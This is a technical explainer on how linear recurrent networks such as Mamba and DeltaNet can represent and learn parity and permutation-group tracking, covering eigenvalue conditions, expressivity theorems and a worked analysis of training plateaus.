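# How linear recurrent networks learn to track parity and permutations

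## What must a linear recurrent network learn to track parity or permutations?

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one token at a time and carries a list of numbers, its state, from each token to the next. In older designs such as the LSTM, the new state is a nonlinear function of the old one. In a linear recurrent network (linear RNN), the new state is a matrix times the old state plus a vector, where both the matrix and the vector depend on the current token. This linearity speeds up training because hardware can work on all positions of a sequence in parallel. The computation needed to read a text grows in proportion to its length, whereas in a transformer, the design behind most language models, it grows with the square of the length. Mamba and DeltaNet are two well-known families of linear RNN, and several recent large language models use layers descended from DeltaNet.

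Linear RNNs are weak at state tracking, which means keeping a discrete fact up to date as a stream of changes comes in. Examples include following a ball under shuffled cups and knowing the value of a variable after a series of assignments. In their standard form, Mamba and DeltaNet fail at even the simplest case, parity, which is the task of telling whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. They fail because the eigenvalues of their matrices are restricted, and theorists have worked out fairly precisely what has to change. It is much less clear how training finds suitable matrices once the restriction is removed, and studying that first requires knowing what suitable matrices look like.

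### Word problems over groups

*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) treats state tracking as a word problem over a group, which is a set of operations that can be chained together and undone. The network reads group elements x_1, x_2, …, x_T and must output the running product y_t = x_1 · x_2 ⋯ x_t at each position t.

Parity is this problem for the group with two elements. Merrill and colleagues compare it to a light switch that 0 leaves alone and 1 flips. The group Z3 has the elements 0, 1 and 2, and its operation is addition modulo 3. Both groups are abelian, meaning that the order of the inputs doesn't change the result. Order does matter in S3, which consists of the six ways to rearrange three objects, and in S5, which consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five.

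A short S3 problem shows what the network has to do. Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues (2026) write it as program code in *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* ("SSM" stands for state-space model, another name for many of these networks). Three variables x, y and z start with the values 0, 1 and 2, and each token swaps the values of two neighbouring variables.

| Token | x, y, z afterwards | Running product |
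|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0, 1, 2 | identity |
| swap x and y | 1, 0, 2 | swap of first and second |
| swap y and z | 1, 2, 0 | cycle of all three |
| swap x and y | 2, 1, 0 | swap of first and third |

If the first two tokens had come in the opposite order, the variables would have held 2, 0, 1 after two steps instead of 1, 2, 0. So a network cannot track the permutation just by counting how often each kind of swap occurred.

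A network can be trained with the correct running product as a label at every step, or with a single label for the whole sequence at the last step. Merrill and colleagues used labels at every step because they make the right function as easy as possible to learn. Trained networks are usually tested on length extrapolation, which is accuracy on sequences longer than any seen in training. A network that fits sequences of length 40 may have learned the group's rule or another function that matches it up to that length, and only longer sequences can distinguish the two.

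### The update, and what an eigenvalue does to it

One layer of a linear RNN computes

h_t = A(x_t) h_(t-1) + b(x_t),  y_t = dec(h_t, x_t).

Here h_t is the state, A(x_t) is the transition matrix, b(x_t) is the additive input term, and dec is a decoder, usually a small feedforward network, that turns the state into an output. Nonlinear functions may produce A and b from the token, and they may sit in the decoder. None of them acts on the path from old state to new. (In practice the state is often a matrix rather than a vector. The transition then acts on each column in the same way, so a vector is enough to explain tracking.)

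Two steps in a row give

h_2 = A(x_2)A(x_1) h_0 + A(x_2) b(x_1) + b(x_2),

which is again a matrix times the old state plus a vector. The same holds for any number of steps. That property allows parallel training, because a computer can merge neighbouring steps in pairs, then merge the pairs, and finish after about log T rounds. It also means that the influence of the starting state after T tokens depends entirely on one product of transition matrices, A(x_T) ⋯ A(x_1).

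A matrix A has an eigenvalue λ if it multiplies some nonzero vector v by λ, so that A v = λ v. Applying A k times then multiplies v by λ^k. With λ = 0.9, about 0.00003 of the original length is left after 100 steps. With λ = 1, v stays the same, and with λ = -1, it keeps its length but flips sign at each step. A real matrix can also have a pair of complex eigenvalues, r·e^(iθ) and r·e^(-iθ). Then there is a plane in which the matrix, in suitable coordinates, rotates vectors by the angle θ and scales them by r.

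Shakerinava and colleagues examine the effect of the additive input term b on a single coordinate with the update h → λh + b. Unless λ = 1, the update has exactly one fixed point, c = b/(1 - λ), and each step multiplies the state's displacement from c by λ. So b only moves the centre of the motion, and λ determines its type. If |λ| < 1, every starting value converges to c, which makes c an attractor, a state (or cycle of states) to which nearby states return. If |λ| = 1 but λ ≠ 1, the state circles c at a constant distance. If |λ| > 1, the state moves ever farther from c unless it starts there. When λ = 1, the state stays still if b is zero and otherwise shifts by b at each step.

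Tracking a group requires circling motion. Group operations can always be undone, so different running products must stay distinct, but a shrinking coordinate merges them. However, a coordinate with |λ| = 1 preserves small errors along with the answer.

### Three transition matrices and a factor of two

Linear RNNs differ mainly in the transition matrices they permit. Mamba uses diagonal matrices, which scale each coordinate of the state independently. DeltaNet uses a single Householder factor, I - βkkᵀ, where the unit vector k and the number β are both computed from the token. This matrix scales the direction k by 1 - β and leaves every perpendicular direction unchanged, so its eigenvalues are 1 - β and a repeated 1. *DeltaProduct* (Siems, Carstensen and colleagues, 2025) multiplies several such factors for each token, each with its own k and β.

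The standard formulas in all three designs keep the adjustable multipliers between 0 and 1. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) proposed extending that range to [-1, 1], which takes one line of code and no extra computation.

| Model | Transition, original range [0,1] | Transition, extended range [-1,1] |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba | Diag(s), with s_i = exp(-Δ·exp(w_i)) and Δ ≥ 0 | Diag(2s - 1) |
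| DeltaNet | I - βkkᵀ, with β = sigmoid(·) | the same, with β = 2·sigmoid(·) |
| DeltaProduct | product of factors I - β_j k_j k_jᵀ, with β_j = sigmoid(·) | the same, with β_j = 2·sigmoid(·) |

For DeltaProduct, the range applies to each factor. The product can have eigenvalues outside that range, which is the reason for using several factors. Under either range, no matrix in the table lengthens a vector, so the recurrence remains stable on long inputs.

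The original range seems natural if these layers are thought of as memories, because a multiplier between 0 and 1 is a rate of forgetting. In DeltaNet, β is also the step size of a correction. The layer compares the value its state holds in the direction k with a new value v, and moves the stored value towards v. With β = 0, the stored value stays the same and the matrix is the identity. With β = 1, v replaces the stored value completely, and the matrix is a projection, which erases what the state held in the direction k. With β = 2, the correction goes twice as far as needed, so the stored value s becomes 2v - s, or -s if v = 0. The matrix is then a reflection, which loses no information, although overshooting would seem like a mistake if the goal were only to store v.

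Using several factors helps only if their directions differ. Two factors with the same k multiply to a single factor with coefficient β_1 + β_2 - β_1β_2. For two reflections with the same k, both coefficients are 2, so the combined coefficient is 2 + 2 - 4 = 0 and the product is the identity.

### Matrices that solve the tasks

For parity a single number is enough as a state. Let

a(0) = 1, a(1) = -1, b = 0, h_0 = 1.

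On the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the state goes through -1, -1, 1, -1. It is negative exactly when the count of ones so far is odd. Grazzi and colleagues give a version that uses the additive input term, with h_0 = 0 and b(1) = 1, so the state moves between 0 and 1 and equals the parity. Both versions use the same transition, but this one flips the state around ½ instead of 0.

A linear recurrent network can also compute parity without a negative number. With a = 1 and b(x) = x, the state counts the ones and the decoder determines whether the count is odd or even. This works on short sequences, so a network trained only on those could learn it. But Grazzi and colleagues note that the count grows with the sequence and eventually exceeds what the state's fixed number of bits can hold, and that the decoder has to learn a function that alternates between two values from one whole number to the next.

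To count modulo 3, the state can cycle through three positions by rotating 120° in the plane. The rotation matrix has rows (-½, -√3/2) and (√3/2, -½), and its eigenvalues are e^(2πi/3) and e^(-2πi/3). Starting from (1, 0), the state moves to (-½, √3/2), then to (-½, -√3/2), then back to (1, 0). The decoder picks the nearest of the three points. For the full Z3 problem, token 0 applies the identity, token 1 applies this rotation, and token 2 applies the rotation by 240°.

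A swap is a reflection. With k = (1, -1, 0)/√2 and β = 2, the factor I - 2kkᵀ has the rows (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which form the permutation matrix that swaps the first two of three entries. Its eigenvalues are -1, 1 and 1. DeltaNet in the extended range can therefore run the S3 example above directly. With h_0 = (0, 1, 2) and no additive input term, the three tokens take the state through (1, 0, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 1, 0), as in the table.

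If two mirrors through the origin meet at an angle θ, reflecting in one and then the other rotates space by 2θ about the line where they meet. In the S3 example, the mirrors for "swap x and y" and "swap y and z" meet at 60°, so after the second token the state has rotated by 120°, which cycles all three values. The product of the two reflections has eigenvalues 1, e^(2πi/3) and e^(-2πi/3), although each reflection has only real ones. So the eigenvalues of single-token matrices don't always show what a network does over several tokens.

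A transition can rotate with only one Householder factor if another matrix supplies the second reflection. Kimi Delta Attention, a descendant of DeltaNet used in recent language models, multiplies one Householder factor by a diagonal matrix. *Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) lets the diagonal entries go down to -1. The matrix Diag(-1, 1) reflects across the vertical axis, so combining it with the Householder factor's reflection can produce a rotation. If the diagonal entries are all non-negative, the eigenvalues are real for any Householder factor.

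### What a non-negative spectrum rules out

Grazzi and colleagues prove that a network needs matrices something like these to solve parity. By their Theorem 1, a fixed-precision linear RNN with finitely many layers can solve parity at all lengths only if, in at least one layer, some token's transition matrix has an eigenvalue that is negative or not real. Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn had proved this for diagonal matrices earlier in 2024; the new theorem also covers DeltaNet.

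The proof feeds the network a long run of ones. The state then depends on the powers A(1)^k, and each entry of such a power is a sum of terms of the form λ^k, possibly times a polynomial in k. If no λ is negative or complex, the fastest-growing term wins in the end, and its sign does not alternate. The entry shrinks to zero, settles at some value, or grows past the largest number the machine can hold. After rounding, all three outcomes look alike: from some k onwards the state no longer changes. Parity, however, changes at every step, so no decoder can recover it, however clever. If there is a second layer, its input has now become constant, and the same argument applies to it. (The proof assumes that the machine computes matrix products exactly and rounds them afterwards, a simplification of what real hardware does.)

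The theorem gives only a weak necessary condition. A complex eigenvalue smaller than 1 in size satisfies it, but a coordinate with such an eigenvalue shrinks toward zero and loses information about earlier inputs. Grazzi and colleagues also show that a product of Householder factors, each with β strictly below 2, has eigenvalues that are equal to 1 or smaller than 1 in size. Without the extended range, therefore, no number of factors yields a true reflection or rotation. With one or two factors and β at most 1, the eigenvalues are real and non-negative, so Theorem 1 rules out parity.

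Theorem 1 leaves open whether the negative eigenvalue must be in a layer that also responds to the token. The two properties could instead be split between stacked layers, with a Mamba layer, which responds to the token but has no negative eigenvalues, on top of an older S4D layer, which has complex eigenvalues but applies the same diagonal matrix whatever the token. A run of ones doesn't rule out this stack, because a fixed transition of -1 alternates when every token is a one. *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* (Khavari, Shakerinava et al., 2025) therefore considers other inputs, such as 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. The transition over each pair "01" is A(1)A(0), which in a Mamba layer is a product of non-negative diagonal matrices and therefore non-negative. The layer's state after each pair stops changing, as before, while parity flips with every pair. The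 same is true of longer repeating cycles that contain an odd number of ones. An S4D layer rotates its state by the same angle at every token, so the total rotation depends on the token's position and not on the number of ones.

Khavari and colleagues prove that stacks of Mamba and S4D layers fail on inputs of this kind, even with skip connections and a learned starting state. Their proof covers diagonal layers. They hypothesize that every linear RNN needs a single layer with both properties, which is plausible but not yet proven.

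### Counting to three, and groups in which order matters

Negative eigenvalues are enough for tracking parity, which is counting modulo 2, but not for counting modulo 3. Grazzi and colleagues show in Theorem 2 that a linear RNN can count modulo m, for any m that is not a power of two, only if some product of its transition matrices has a complex eigenvalue. The product consists of one matrix in the first layer, two in the second, four in the third, and so on.

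Suppose all those eigenvalues are real. On a run of ones, the powers λ^k converge separately for even and odd k, so the first layer ends up alternating between at most two states. The second layer then receives an input with period two, and the same reasoning applied to pairs of steps shows that its period divides four. After L layers the period divides 2^L, so it is never a multiple of 3. This excludes the extended Mamba at any depth, since products of real diagonal matrices are real and diagonal. It also excludes DeltaNet with one layer, because a single Householder factor is symmetric and so has only real eigenvalues.

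A two-layer DeltaNet avoids this limit. Its first layer can record whether the position is odd or even, and the second can use that bit to alternate between two sets of reflections, so that consecutive reflections combine into rotations. This construction comes from Grazzi and colleagues, and *DeltaProduct*, by Siems and colleagues, extends it to the symmetries of any regular polygon. The symmetries of an equilateral triangle form the group S3, so two layers of DeltaNet can represent S3 with all six elements as tokens.

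Grazzi and colleagues prove in Theorem 3 that one layer is enough for any finite group, provided each token gets enough Householder factors. If no token moves more than k objects, k - 1 factors are enough. The proof writes every group element as a permutation matrix, which Cayley's theorem allows for any finite group, and breaks the permutation into at most k - 1 swaps, each of which is a reflection. This construction uses two factors for S3, three for S4 and four for S5. Two factors in two dimensions are enough for cyclic groups such as Z3, and a single number that is 1 or -1 is enough for parity. If every token is a swap, one factor is enough even for S5, because each step is a single reflection even though the running product can reach all 120 permutations.

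Another option is to keep the matrices diagonal but allow complex entries. Shakerinava and colleagues show that, at finite precision, one layer of this type can track a group if and only if the group is abelian.

Without the additive input term, the order of the tokens cannot matter because diagonal matrices commute. With it, the updates h → λh + b and h → λ'h + b' need not commute. The proof rules out this possibility in two steps. First, suppose some token x shrinks a coordinate. In a finite group, repeating x some number n of times is equivalent to doing nothing, so many blocks of n repetitions can be inserted anywhere without changing the correct answer. But these insertions drive the coordinate to its fixed point and erase whatever it held, so the network can do without that coordinate. The same argument eliminates coordinates that grow or drift, except that they overflow instead of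 reaching a fixed point. Only pure rotations remain. Second, suppose two tokens rotate the same coordinate about different centres c_1 and c_2. Turning by some angle about one centre and back by the same angle about the other shifts the state by a fixed amount, and repeating the pair makes the state grow without bound. So all tokens must rotate the coordinate about a common centre, and rotations of a single complex coordinate about a common centre commute.

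Adding layers lets a network track more groups, and the same work determines exactly which ones. A network of k complex diagonal layers can track a group G if and only if there is a chain of k steps from the trivial group up to G, in which each group is a normal subgroup of the next and each quotient is abelian. Roughly, G must break down into k abelian pieces. For S3 the chain has two steps, from the identity to the three rotations of a triangle and from there to the whole group.

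The corresponding two-layer network is simple enough to run by hand. It treats each permutation as a flip or no flip, followed by a turn of 0, 1 or 2 thirds of a circle. The first layer holds a sign, which every flip reverses. The second layer holds an angle, and it adds the token's turn if the updated sign is positive and subtracts it if the sign is negative. "Swap x and y" is a flip with no turn, and "swap y and z" is a flip with a turn of 2. The three tokens of the earlier example take the pair (sign, angle) from (+, 0) to (-, 0), then to (+, 2), then to (-, 2). The last pair is correct because the three tokens together amount to the swap of first and third. That swap is a flip with a turn of 1, which also leads from (+, 0) to (-, 2), since one third backwards equals two thirds forwards.

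No such chain exists for S5, because the even permutations of five objects form a 60-element group, A5, that is not abelian and has no normal subgroups except itself and the trivial group. Complex diagonal layers therefore fail on S5 at every fixed depth. Merrill and colleagues had reached a related conclusion using circuit complexity. The product of many diagonal matrices reduces to products of numbers, one per coordinate, which constant-depth circuits with threshold gates (the class TC0) can compute. The word problem of S5 is as hard as any problem in the class NC1, which most complexity theorists believe is larger than TC0. If they are right, no diagonal network with a fixed number of layers solves this word problem.

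The circuit argument depends on an unproved conjecture but allows the number of bits per number to grow slowly with input length, while the group-theoretic argument depends on no conjecture but assumes a fixed number of bits. Merrill and colleagues also prove that the limit doesn't apply when the transition matrix can be both dense and dependent on the token, because a single such layer can simulate any finite automaton.

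### Turning a cube

Two Householder factors per token are enough to track either S4 or A5. Counting swaps gives three for S4 and four for A5, but that count assumes that the state lists the objects in their current order, and a network can store a permutation in other ways.

Each rotation of a cube permutes the four diagonals through its centre, and different rotations give different permutations. The cube has 24 rotations: the identity, nine about axes through opposite faces, eight about axes through opposite corners and six about axes through the midpoints of opposite edges. There are also 24 permutations of four things, so the cube's rotation group is isomorphic to S4. A regular dodecahedron contains five inscribed cubes, and its 60 rotations produce exactly the 60 even permutations of these cubes, so its rotation group is isomorphic to A5.

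Every rotation in three dimensions is a product of two reflections whose mirrors both contain the rotation axis and meet at half the rotation angle. A network can therefore keep a point in three-dimensional space as its state, start it off all the axes and mirrors of the solid, and rotate it with each token. The point can reach 24 positions for S4 and 60 for A5, and the decoder identifies which one it is in. Siems and colleagues give this explanation in *DeltaProduct*, after noticing that trained networks tracked both groups with fewer factors than the theorem suggested.

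A group problem has several correct sets of eigenvalues, so one has to know which realisation of the group a trained network uses before judging its eigenvalues right or wrong. As a permutation matrix, a swap of two objects out of four has the eigenvalues -1, 1, 1 and 1. As a rotation of the cube, the same swap is a half-turn about an edge axis, with the eigenvalues -1, -1 and 1.

S5 does not fit into three dimensions in this way. The *DeltaProduct* appendix mistakenly identifies it with the full symmetry group of the dodecahedron, reflections included. Both groups have 120 elements, but the dodecahedron's group includes the map that sends every point to its opposite, which commutes with every other element. In S5, only the identity commutes with everything. In *Complex KDA*, Siems and colleagues show that a single layer with up to three Householder factors cannot track S5 if no transition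 lengthens a vector and the network can reach only finitely many states. Four factors suffice by Theorem 3, so four is the minimum under those assumptions.

The following table compares the results for networks in which any group element can appear as a token. "At most" means that a depth suffices but may not be the smallest.

| Group | Mamba, range [-1,1] | Complex diagonal layers | DeltaNet, range [-1,1] | DeltaProduct, one layer, range [-1,1] |
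|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 1 layer | 1 layer | 1 layer | 1 factor |
| Z3 | impossible | 1 layer | 2 layers | 2 factors |
| S3 | impossible | 2 layers | 2 layers | 2 factors |
| S4 | impossible | 3 layers | at most 4 layers | 2 factors |
| A5 | impossible | impossible | at most 4 layers | 2 factors |
| S5 | impossible | impossible | at most 4 layers | 4 factors |

Mamba's column follows from Theorem 2, because each group listed below parity contains a cycle of three, and repeating that cycle amounts to counting modulo 3.

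### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

The results in the table concern only whether suitable weights exist. A theorem that two layers can track S3 gives one setting of the parameters that works, but doesn't establish whether gradient descent, starting from random weights, will get close to it. The impossibility results show that some networks can't be correct at all lengths, but those networks may still fit every sequence in their training sets. Khavari and colleagues found that standard Mamba fits parity on sequences of eight tokens but does no better than guessing on longer ones.

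Even for parity, the network must learn eigenvalues of -1 and 1, which lie at the limits of the extended range. That range comes from a sigmoid or an exponential, which approaches its limits without reaching them. Grazzi and colleagues point out that -1 and 1 are therefore strictly outside the range, but that rounding puts them back in. Training has to push a parameter a long way for that rounding to happen. An eigenvalue of -0.99 flips the sign correctly, but only 37 per cent of the signal remains after a hundred ones, and less than 1 per cent after five hundred.

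A two-layer network can fail in more ways, since the second layer's rotation is useful only if the first layer already holds the right sign. Siems and colleagues report in *DeltaProduct* that two-layer DeltaNet does poorly on S3 in practice, even though they proved that it can represent the solution. The two-layer complex diagonal networks that Shakerinava and colleagues trained on S3 did not extrapolate either. When they instead started training from weights close to the hand-built solution, the network learned the task and remained accurate on sequences at least four times as long as those it had trained on. The network could therefore represent the solution, and gradient descent could preserve it, but training did not find it from an ordinary random start.

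## Why does the loss stay flat before parity is learned?

When a recurrent network trains on parity, its loss can stay level for a long time, called a plateau, before it falls. In a calculation with a single adjustable number, the loss slopes down all the way to the correct eigenvalue, but for long strings the slope gets so small that training makes hardly any progress. The plateau in this calculation is therefore not caused by a false minimum, which is a wrong solution that no small change to the weights improves.

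There seems to be no published theorem on how gradient descent finds a negative eigenvalue when the transition depends on the token. Exact theories exist for networks with one fixed transition, but those networks cannot compute parity. The calculation is therefore an illustration to check against theorems about related problems.

### A network with one adjustable number

Suppose training chooses the number a by which a 1 multiplies the state in the one-number parity network from the previous section. As before, the state starts at 1 and a 0 leaves it unchanged. The output is the state, which is a^N after a string with N ones. The correct answer is (-1)^N, which is 1 for even and -1 for odd. Training adjusts a by gradient descent on the squared error after the last token, averaged over all strings of T random bits.

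The bits are independent, so the average of a^(2N) is ((1+a²)/2)^T, and the average of a^N·(-1)^N is ((1-a)/2)^T. This gives the loss

L(a) = ((1+a²)/2)^T - 2((1-a)/2)^T + 1

and its slope

L'(a) = T·a((1+a²)/2)^(T-1) + T((1-a)/2)^(T-1).

The first term of the slope comes from the size of the output and pulls a towards zero from either side. The second comes from the agreement between output and answer and always pushes a down towards -1. When a is positive, both terms lower it. When a is negative, say a = -c with c between 0 and 1, the first term raises a, but the second is larger because 1 + c exceeds 1 + c² and the first has an extra factor of c. The slope is therefore positive for every a from 1 down to just above -1, so gradient descent with small steps always moves a towards -1.

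At a = 0, however, the slope is only T/2^(T-1), because very few strings contribute to it. Each 1 multiplies the state by a, so at a = 0 any 1 erases the state. A string with k ones multiplies the state by a^k, and for k ≥ 1 the derivative of a^k at a = 0 is nonzero only when k = 1. Only T of the 2^T strings have exactly one 1. For T = 40 that is about one string in 27 billion, so a run that samples its training strings at random would almost always compute a gradient of exactly zero.

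To convert slopes into times, we measure time in units of 1/η steps, where η is the learning rate. At a rate of 0.01, one unit is 100 steps. When a is below 0, the second term dominates, and integrating it shows that a takes about 2^(T-1)/(T(T-2)) units of time to leave zero.

| Length T | Slope at a = 0 | Time from a = 1 to a = 0 | Time to leave a = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 38 | 6 |
| 20 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 20,000 | 1,500 |
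| 40 | 7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.1 × 10¹⁰ | 4 × 10⁸ |

A run that starts at a = 1 begins with a loss of 2. At T = 40 the loss drops almost to 1 in less than a tenth of a unit, because the network quickly learns to keep its output small. Then a moves slowly through small positive values, where the slope falls to a minimum of about a seventh of its value at zero, near a = 0.08. This is why the third column is so much larger than the fourth. After a reaches -0.5, the rest of the way takes fewer than 100 units, so the eigenvalue would appear to jump on a plot of the whole run.

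In the original range [0,1], the same slope drives a down to 0, where the range ends. The loss there is 1 - 2^(-T), the lowest value the range allows, and the network outputs 0 for every string except the one made entirely of zeros. Gradient descent settles on this complete forgetting because the range contains no correct solution. If training acts on a directly, the two ranges produce the same loss curve until a reaches 0. A flat loss is therefore not enough to tell whether a network lacks the necessary eigenvalues or is still moving toward them.

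Real networks with eigenvalues in the original range can still fit short strings by counting the ones. In *Revisiting Bi-Linear State Transitions in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ebrahimi and Memisevic (2025) trained a standard one-layer Mamba on parity with 2 to 10 bits. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.99 at those lengths and 0.00 at length 500. So the end of a plateau does not prove that a negative eigenvalue has appeared.

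### Short strings remove the plateau

If the network is trained on the correct parity at every step, as in the group-word experiments of Merrill and colleagues, the slope is the average of the slopes for lengths 1 to T. At a = 0 these are 1, 1, 3/4, 1/2, 5/16 and so on. Their sum is close to 4, so the average is about 4/T. For T = 40 this is 0.1, more than a billion times the slope with a single label at the end. The first five positions contribute almost nine tenths of the sum.

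For long strings, and for a not too close to 1 or -1, the averaged slope has the simple form

(4/T) · (1 - a + a²)/(1 - a²)²,

which never falls below about 3.6/T. So the plateau doesn't merely shrink; it disappears. Moving a from 1 to the neighbourhood of -1 takes roughly T/4 units, or ten units at T = 40, compared with more than ten billion for a label at the last step only.

Mixing lengths has a similar effect even when the loss counts only the final answer. Grazzi and colleagues trained their parity networks on strings of 3 to 40 bits. If all those lengths are equally common, the slope at a = 0 is about 0.05, and strings of 3 to 7 bits account for 93 per cent of it. Ebrahimi and Memisevic did compute the loss only on the final answer, but their lengths of 2 to 10 give a slope of about 0.33. Both slopes are much steeper than the plateau that the calculation predicts for a fixed length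 of 40, so success in those experiments is not evidence that gradient descent can cross such a plateau.

A curriculum that starts with short strings and lengthens them later works because *a* leaves the flat region before training on long strings begins. For T = 40, the slope is 4.7 at *a* = -0.9, compared with 7 × 10⁻¹¹ at *a* = 0. For the long strings, the value of *a* when training on them begins matters more than the order.

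In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) used a curriculum on a harder problem, tracking S5 in traces of Python code. The traces contained 8, 16, 32 or 64 commands that shuffle variables, and print statements revealed part of the current state after every 1, 2, 4 or 8 commands. DeltaNet with the extended eigenvalue range learned the task in all five runs. All the architectures compared were trained on the same curriculum, so the results don't show how much the curriculum contributed. In a separate test, they fine-tuned a pretrained transformer on traces of 64 commands, with prints every 1 to 4 commands. Its accuracy fell quickly as the prints became rarer. This fits the general expectation that sparse labels make learning harder, although a transformer has no transition eigenvalue for training to move.

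In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved that intermediate labels help a nonlinear recurrent network learn a version of parity in which only half of the d input bits count and the network must discover which half. These labels give the parities of pairs of relevant bits, then of groups of four, and so on up a binary tree. With them, a simple recurrent network with the ReLU nonlinearity provably learns the task in a number of gradient updates polynomial in d. Without them, the task is a standard example of a problem on which gradient methods need exponential time.

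This is evidence that dense supervision helps, but through a different mechanism. In the construction of Wies and colleagues, each intermediate answer becomes an input to the network, so the next answer depends on just two earlier ones. The one-number model doesn't take earlier answers as inputs, and the extra labels help because they add short, easy problems to the loss and the same number works for both short and long problems.

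### Accuracy improves before the loss

A decoder that reads only the sign of the state is right half the time when a is positive, because the sign is then always positive. Once a is negative, the sign flips with every 1, so the decoder is always right, at any length, as long as the machine can represent the shrinking state. Accuracy therefore jumps from 50 to 100 per cent as a crosses zero, but at T = 40 the loss stays flat for another 400 million units.

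The comparison is a little unfair to the loss, because a trained readout could multiply a weak state by a large number. If the readout uses the best multiplier for the current a, the loss becomes

1 - [(1-a)²/(2(1+a²))]^T.

The table compares the three measures at T = 40.

| a | Accuracy from the sign | Loss, output equal to the state | Loss, best multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
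| -0.1 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| -0.5 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| -0.77 | 100% | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| -0.9 | 100% | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| -0.99 | 100% | 0.03 | 0.00 |

Even with the best multiplier, the loss does not halve until a is near -0.77, where that multiplier is almost 70. The squared error stays high because the size of the state depends on the number of ones. A string with ten ones ends with a much larger state than one with thirty, so no single multiplier brings both to the correct size.

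When training includes short strings, the eigenvalue a moves steadily, but the loss on strings of length 40 still barely changes until a is most of the way to its final value. Someone who monitored only the loss on long strings would see it drop suddenly, even though a had been changing all along.

How far this applies to a full layer depends on the decoder. Grazzi and colleagues describe the DeltaNet decoder as usually containing a normalisation step, which enlarges small states. With this step, the loss might follow the sign more closely than it does in the table.

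### The last stretch to -1

The loss is sharply curved near a = -1, where its curvature is T(T+1)/2, or 820 at T = 40. Plain gradient descent overshoots and diverges there if the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the curvature, about 0.0024. With a learning rate below that limit, one unit of time takes at least 410 steps, and leaving a = 0 takes about 150 billion steps. A learning rate small enough to be stable near a = -1 is therefore far too small to leave a = 0 in a practical number of steps.

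The sharpness is a general consequence of long memory. Zucchet and Orvieto (2024), in *Recurrent neural networks*, call it the curse of memory. A recurrent network applies the same update repeatedly, so the longer its state retains information, the more updates a single parameter change affects. They find that gradients can explode for this reason even if all eigenvalues stay below 1 in magnitude and the state remains stable.

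Optimisers such as Adam, which divide each step by the recent size of the gradient, would cross a smooth plateau faster than the table of times suggests. At T = 40, the gain is limited because Adam's default settings add 10⁻⁸, which is larger than the slope at zero, to the divisor. Rescaling also doesn't help if the sampled strings contribute no gradient.

In practice a is not a free number. In extended DeltaNet it is 1 - 2·sigmoid(z), and training adjusts z. At a = 0 this makes a move four times more slowly than in the calculation above. Near -1 it changes the form of the approach. Let ε = 1 + a be the remaining gap. A change in z alters the gap by an amount proportional to the gap itself, and gradient descent pays this factor twice, once in computing the gradient and once in converting the step in z back to a. So ε shrinks at the rate T(T+1)/2 · ε³, and after a long time t

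ε ≈ 1/√(T(T+1)·t).

If a were trained directly, the gap would shrink exponentially. With the sigmoid, it shrinks as a power law, and each further tenfold reduction takes a hundred times as long. At T = 40, the gap takes about 6 units of time to reach 0.01 and about 600 to reach 0.001.

### Where training starts

The time on the plateau depends heavily on the eigenvalue's starting value. If the weights that produce z are small at first, the sigmoid is near ½, β is near 1, and extended DeltaNet starts with an eigenvalue near 0, so only the last column of the table of times applies. For extended Mamba, the eigenvalue is 2s - 1 with s = exp(-Δ·exp(w)), so it is zero only if Δ·exp(w) is about 0.69. Any coordinate that starts out forgetting slowly has both s and its eigenvalue near 1, so the longer part of the plateau is still ahead of it.

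The one-number model also assumes that a 0 leaves the state alone. A real network has to learn this too. Let a 0 multiply the state by p and a 1 by q. The loss becomes

((p²+q²)/2)^T - 2((p-q)/2)^T + 1,

with a solution at p = 1, q = -1. Information about the task now enters only through the difference p - q. If p and q start out equal and positive, they shrink together towards zero and never separate. The point p = q = 0 isn't a minimum, since the loss falls if p rises and q drops, but the slope there is zero for any length above 1. If p and q differ by δ at the start, separating them takes at least about (2/δ)^(T-2)/(T(T-2)) units. For T = 10 and δ = 1 that is 3 units. For δ = 0.1 it is 300 million.

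Training a(0) is therefore harmless if a 0 already preserves the state, but very harmful if the two tokens start out nearly alike. In DeltaNet, this depends on the keys, the directions k on which the tokens act. If the keys for 0 and 1 are nearly perpendicular, as random directions in a high-dimensional space are, reading a 0 hardly disturbs the direction on which a 1 acts, so p is near 1 and q is near 0. If the keys are similar, both tokens erase the same direction, so p and q both start near 0. This inference from the formula suggests that the initial keys could matter as much as the initial β.

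Ebrahimi and Memisevic started all recurrent weights between -0.01 and 0.01. If every string had length 10, a start that close to zero would leave the two-number model stuck for any practical length of time. But their shortest strings have two bits, and at T = 2 any small difference between p and q grows exponentially, so even a few of these strings are enough to separate p and q.

The collapse towards zero has a proven counterpart in deep linear networks, which multiply matrices layer by layer as a linear recurrence does step by step. Shamir (2018), in *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks*, analysed a product of k numbers, each trained by gradient descent. If all of them start close to 1 and the target is negative, the number of steps needed to converge grows at least exponentially with k. In an example with seven numbers and a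 target of -1, the numbers first shrink together, so their product falls close to zero. Each number's gradient contains the product of the others, which is also close to zero, so progress almost stops. Eventually one number turns negative, and then the rest grow and the loss falls.

A recurrent network reuses the same number at every 1, whereas the factors in Shamir's network are independent, so one can change sign while the others stay positive. This difference could matter, but the one-number calculation shows that the exponential dependence remains when the number is shared, provided all strings are long. Shamir also trained products of two to eight 25 × 25 matrices towards minus the identity, and the results suggested exponential growth there too, so extra dimensions alone may not remove the problem.

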